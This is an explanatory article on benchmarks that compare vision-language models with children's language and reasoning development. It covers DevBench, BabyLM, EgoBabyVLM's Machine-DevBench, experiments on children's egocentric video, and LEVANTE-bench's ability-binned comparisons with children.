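Another limit is that some tasks use cartoon pictures. Children see plenty of cartoons in books, but a model trained mainly on photographs may fail an item because it doesn't recognise the drawing. This task demand could make the model's grammar look worse than it is.

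Finally, the team compared models with different architectures. CVCL and CLIP-large also differ in size and in the amount and kind of data they learned from, so the comparison can't show whether the child's-eye video caused the gap between them. A cleaner experiment would train the same network on different data and test it at matching points in training. The OpenCLIP analysis holds the design constant, but it covers only one model and one training set. In 2026 Tan and colleagues could not repeat this analysis with the newer models in LEVANTE-bench because, to their knowledge, no prominent family of vision–language models had released its training checkpoints.

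## How later benchmarks used and revised DevBench

### BabyLM's hidden test

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge adopted part of DevBench within months. Entrants in the 2024 challenge could train on at most 100 million words, and those in the multimodal track could also use pictures. On 30 August the organisers released two sets of tests they had kept hidden, and DevBench was the one with pictures. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry in the multimodal track beat the organisers' baseline models. On DevBench, the two baselines, Flamingo and GIT, scored 59.5 and 51.1. The best entry scored 48.1 in the main results and 49.0 in a more detailed table.

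These scores mostly measure accuracy. BabyLM's evaluation guide shows that the organisers used only three of the seven tasks and averaged the first three rows below:

| | Flamingo | GIT |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, % correct | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Grammar test, % correct | 51.3 | 38.2 |
| THINGS, correlation with people × 100 | 46.5 | 32.6 |
| **DevBench score** | **59.5** | **51.1** |
| Vocabulary, similarity to people | 75.2 | 75.3 |
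| Grammar test, similarity to people | 47.7 | 44.7 |

Only the THINGS part of the score depends on human answers, and those come from adults, so children's answers did not affect the 59.5.

The organisers published similarity to people separately for the other two tasks. They calculated it as exp(−*D*), where *D* is the KL divergence, and multiplied by 100, so 100 is a perfect match. Using these scores in the average would not have changed the order of the two baselines. A model can do badly and still score fairly high on this scale. When Meta researchers later ran DevBench's grammar test, models at chance had a divergence of about 0.91, which converts to 40. If BabyLM used the same human answers, GIT's 44.7 is only a little better than guessing.

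### Meta's objections to DevBench

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) replaced all the test items. Most of the team works at Meta, but it also includes Tan and Frank, so some of the criticism of DevBench comes from people who designed it.

Their first complaint is that DevBench has too few trials. The looking-while-listening task has 75, covering 28 words, and the grammar test has 77. A model that guesses on 75 two-picture trials will score between 39% and 61% about 19 times out of 20. CVCL, the model trained on one child's video, scored 59.2% on looking-while-listening, so its result could be luck.

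They also object that DevBench tests words a model may never have encountered. In the vocabulary task, 21% of the words are absent from the speech in BabyView, a large collection of videos from children's head-mounted cameras. Only 6% are absent from the captioned photographs the team used for comparison. A model trained on BabyView is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it learns.

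Finally, the team point out that DevBench covers few grammatical constructions, and that its pictures, many made for infant experiments, may differ in simple visual features that a model can exploit without understanding the word.

### Building a test from the training words

The new test, Machine-DevBench, has about 3,700 trials. Software generates them from the text that a model learned from, in four steps:

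1. It counts how often each word occurs and sorts the words into frequency bins, from those that occur once to those that occur more than 512 times. It drops words that would be hard to draw.
2. Gemma 4, a Google model, writes a caption for each word and another for a contrasting word. For grammar it writes pairs of sentences, such as "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog". The captions may contain only words from the training text.
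3. FLUX.2, an image generator, makes a picture for each caption, in a photographic style and a cartoon style.
4. Other models check the results and discard trials in which the pictures don't fit the captions.

The model has to match text to one of two pictures, so guessing is right half the time. For nouns, the wrong picture comes from the same category as the right one, such as a cat for "dog". For adjectives, both pictures show the same kind of object, such as a red mug and a blue mug. The grammar trials cover eight constructions, including negation, prepositions, counting and relative clauses. For their own experiments, Lin and colleagues used words that occurred in all four of their training sets, so every model took the same test.

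Nouns make up almost half of the trials, and some of the grammar tasks are still small. Negation has 74 trials, fewer than DevBench's whole grammar test, so a score for negation alone is about as noisy as the scores the team criticised.

The automatic checks could also favour some models. Lin and colleagues used Perception Encoder, a Meta model, to check the single-word trials and kept only those in which it scored the right picture higher. A model from the same family then got 98.7% on those tasks, compared with 87.3% for a large CLIP model. They acknowledge that their choice of models for writing and checking the trials could raise or lower some scores. This matters less for the small models they trained themselves, all with the same recipes.

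### What models learned from children's video

*The BabyView dataset* (2024) describes video of children's everyday experience as their "training data". Lin and colleagues used a version with 863 hours of video from children aged 6 to 30 months. They compared it with egocentric video from adults (Ego4D), instructional videos from HowTo100M, and captioned photographs (COCO-MC).

They trained CLIP+ (a similarity model) and a small version of LLaVA (a generation model) on each set. Every training set had about 1.12 million words and 400,000 to 500,000 image-text pairs.

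The team also measured how well the words in each set matched the pictures. They used an existing CLIP model to score the real pairs and random pairs, and calculated how far apart the two groups of scores were. On this measure, 0 means the real pairs score no differently from random ones, and 1 means the scores don't overlap at all.

| Training set | Match between words and pictures | CLIP+, % correct | LLaVA, % correct |
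|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| COCO-MC | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The BabyView models showed almost no learning on Machine-DevBench. CLIP+ got 52.0% of the nouns right, although every noun was in its training text. CVCL's results had left open whether models trained on children's video fail because the test words are missing from their training text. Missing words can't be the main reason here. On DevBench's own vocabulary task, a model that guessed on the 21% of words that were missing and knew all the others would get 84%. BabyView CLIP+ got 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

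To test whether poorly matched words and pictures were the cause, the team gave some of the COCO-MC photographs the wrong captions, kept the number of pairs the same, and trained the models again.

| Share of captions shuffled | CLIP+, % correct | LLaVA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 25% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| 50% | 64.6 | 55.3 |
| 75% | 61.2 | 50.9 |
| 100% | 48.8 | 49.4 |

This is good evidence that mismatched captions harm learning, because nothing else changed. CLIP+ still learned with many mismatched captions, though. With three-quarters of the captions wrong, it had only about 120,000 correct pairs left and still did better than when trained on the instructional videos. LLaVA was back near chance at that level of mismatch.

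The experiment doesn't prove that mismatch accounts for all of BabyView's low scores. BabyView's utterances average five words, while COCO-MC's captions average ten, and video from a camera on a toddler's head looks different from composed photographs. Shuffled captions are also mismatched at random, whereas speech that doesn't match what a child sees at that moment may match what the child sees seconds later. The models were trained on single frames, and Lin and colleagues say that models designed for video might detect a signal that theirs missed.

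The comparison with children also needs care, because 1.12 million words is roughly a month of the speech around a child by Frank's soft upper limit, and nobody would expect a child to understand relative clauses after a month. The experiment does show that these two designs learn much less from a month's worth of ordinary speech than from the same number of words in captions.

In Meta's *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*, other researchers try to do better with the same recordings. They must train on BabyView alone, with no other images, video, text or audio, so any improvement has to come from the learning method.

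### What an accuracy score loses

Machine-DevBench dropped the comparison with human answers that made DevBench unusual. Its main score is accuracy, and it has no human answers for its generated pictures, so it can show that a model confuses dogs with cats, but not whether two-year-olds confuse them as often.

To support the new test, Machine-DevBench, Lin and colleagues also ran their 16 trained models on DevBench, leaving out word association because it gives every model the same score. They report that Machine-DevBench scores correlate strongly with both accuracy and similarity to people on DevBench. The correlations calculated from their tables are about 0.99 for accuracy and 0.90 for similarity.

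These 16 models are a poor sample for deciding whether accuracy can stand in for similarity, despite the correlation of 0.90. Eight scored below 54% on Machine-DevBench, and ten were trained on some version of COCO-MC. The correlation largely reflects the difference between models that learned something and models that learned almost nothing.

Even this group has exceptions. CLIP+ trained on instructional videos was less accurate on Machine-DevBench than LLaVA trained on COCO-MC (56.1% against 61.9%), but its overall similarity to people on DevBench was higher (0.553 against 0.540). Its correlation with adults' judgements on THINGS was 0.407, the highest of any model the team tested. A model may learn something from instructional videos about how people group objects that it wouldn't learn from captioned photographs, and an accuracy score would not measure this.

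For the BabyView models, though, accuracy is probably the right thing to measure. A model that performs at chance has no error pattern to compare with a child's, so researchers first need to find out whether it has learned anything. Thousands of trials on familiar words do that better than 75 trials on words that may not have been in its training data. Once such models score well above chance, researchers will need to show the generated pictures to children to compare their errors with the models'.

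### LEVANTE-bench and older children

Tan, Frank and colleagues released LEVANTE-bench a month after EgoBabyVLM. It kept and expanded the human comparison, using data from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a project that gives the same tasks to children in different countries. LEVANTE-bench shares some material with *DevBench*, whose grammar test took its pictures from LEVANTE's collection.

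The LEVANTE data cover 1,547 children aged 5 to 12: 1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. They gave 309,108 answers across six multiple-choice tasks. Two of them, vocabulary and sentence understanding, resemble the tasks in DevBench. The other four are maths, theory of mind, matrix reasoning (choosing the shape that completes a pattern) and mental rotation (choosing the picture that shows the same shape turned round). In DevBench each task had its own participants, but in LEVANTE the same children usually take all the tasks, so researchers can also ask which tasks are harder for children than for models.

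Tan and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a close match to children's behaviour. In AI safety, the word usually refers to a model's goals and values, which LEVANTE-bench doesn't test.

DevBench grouped children by age. LEVANTE-bench groups them by ability, because the tests are adaptive: a child who does well gets harder questions. The children who answer a fractions question are therefore mostly the stronger ones, and their answers aren't comparable with everybody's answers to an easy addition. To put the children on one scale, LEVANTE estimates an ability *θ* for each child and a difficulty *δ* for each item. In the simplest version,

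*P*(correct) = exp(*θ* − *δ*) / (1 + exp(*θ* − *δ*))

A child whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child one point above has a 73% chance. These figures ignore lucky guesses, which the actual models allow for. The researchers divided the children into bins one point wide and left out any item with fewer than ten answers in a bin. An able six-year-old and a struggling ten-year-old can end up in the same bin, so the results reflect ability and only indirectly age.

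### Ten runs and the options a model never picks

LEVANTE-bench tests only generation models. The team ran each model at least ten times on every item, changed the order of the options between runs, and calculated the share of runs in which the model chose each option. If a model picked the kitten in eight of ten runs and the puppy in the other two, the shares were 0.8 and 0.2.

An option that the model never picked would have a share of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite if even one child picked it. To avoid this, the team added a trillionth (10⁻¹²) to each share, but the divergence can still be very large. For example, if 20% of the children picked the puppy and the model never did, that option alone adds 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 10⁻¹²), or about 5.2. If the model had picked the puppy in one run out of ten, the option would have added only 0.14.

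The difference between those two numbers could be due to chance. A model with a 10% chance of picking the puppy on each run has a 35% chance of never picking it in ten runs. Tan and colleagues note that more precise estimates would need many more runs, which are expensive.

On DevBench's measure, a model that guessed already looked closer to young children than to adults. The penalty also pushes accurate models away from the weaker children. If a group's answers split 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, with the largest share on the right answer, a model that guesses evenly has a divergence of 0.07, while a model that is always right has one of about 15. If 97% of an abler group are right and the other 3% all make the same mistake, the guessing model has a divergence of 1.25 and the accurate one 0.69. More accurate models can therefore look closer to abler children even if none of the models makes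 a characteristically childlike mistake.

### Where models and children differed

Tan and colleagues found this kind of order on maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind. They interpret it as a sign that small models can match weaker children's errors, as in DevBench. They may be right, but scattered answers could produce much of the same result. Comparing each model with a random guesser in each bin would help separate the two explanations.

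No such order appeared on vocabulary, the task on which DevBench had found its trend. It's hard to say why, because the two benchmarks used different models, grouped the children differently and calculated the models' shares differently. Language might also be a reason. The main comparison appears to use the models' answers to the English items and the answers of children from all three countries. About two-thirds of the children were in Colombia, and a word that is hard in English may be easy in Spanish.

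Across the six tasks, larger and more accurate models tended to do poorly on the same tasks as children did, but even the best match was weaker than the match between two random halves of the children. Within a task, the items that were hard for children were usually only slightly more likely to be hard for models. Children were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions than the models were. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate mentally, but harder for models.

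Every model scored close to chance on mental rotation. The models' response patterns were still fairly close to the children's in every ability bin, so low divergence on this task isn't evidence of a shared ability. The team tried many prompts on some of the smaller models, but none reliably beat chance once the team had corrected for a preference for one answer position. The newest models in the main test were GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the result may no longer hold for the best ones.

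The wording of the prompt made a large difference on other tasks. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored between 48.2% and 84.1% on vocabulary depending on the instructions. Telling it to reason step by step worked worst, because small models often ran out of allotted text before answering. This is another effect of task demands, and it changes the error patterns as well as the scores. The team used the same short prompt for every model, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a small model's apparent resemblance to a weaker child may partly depend on that prompt.
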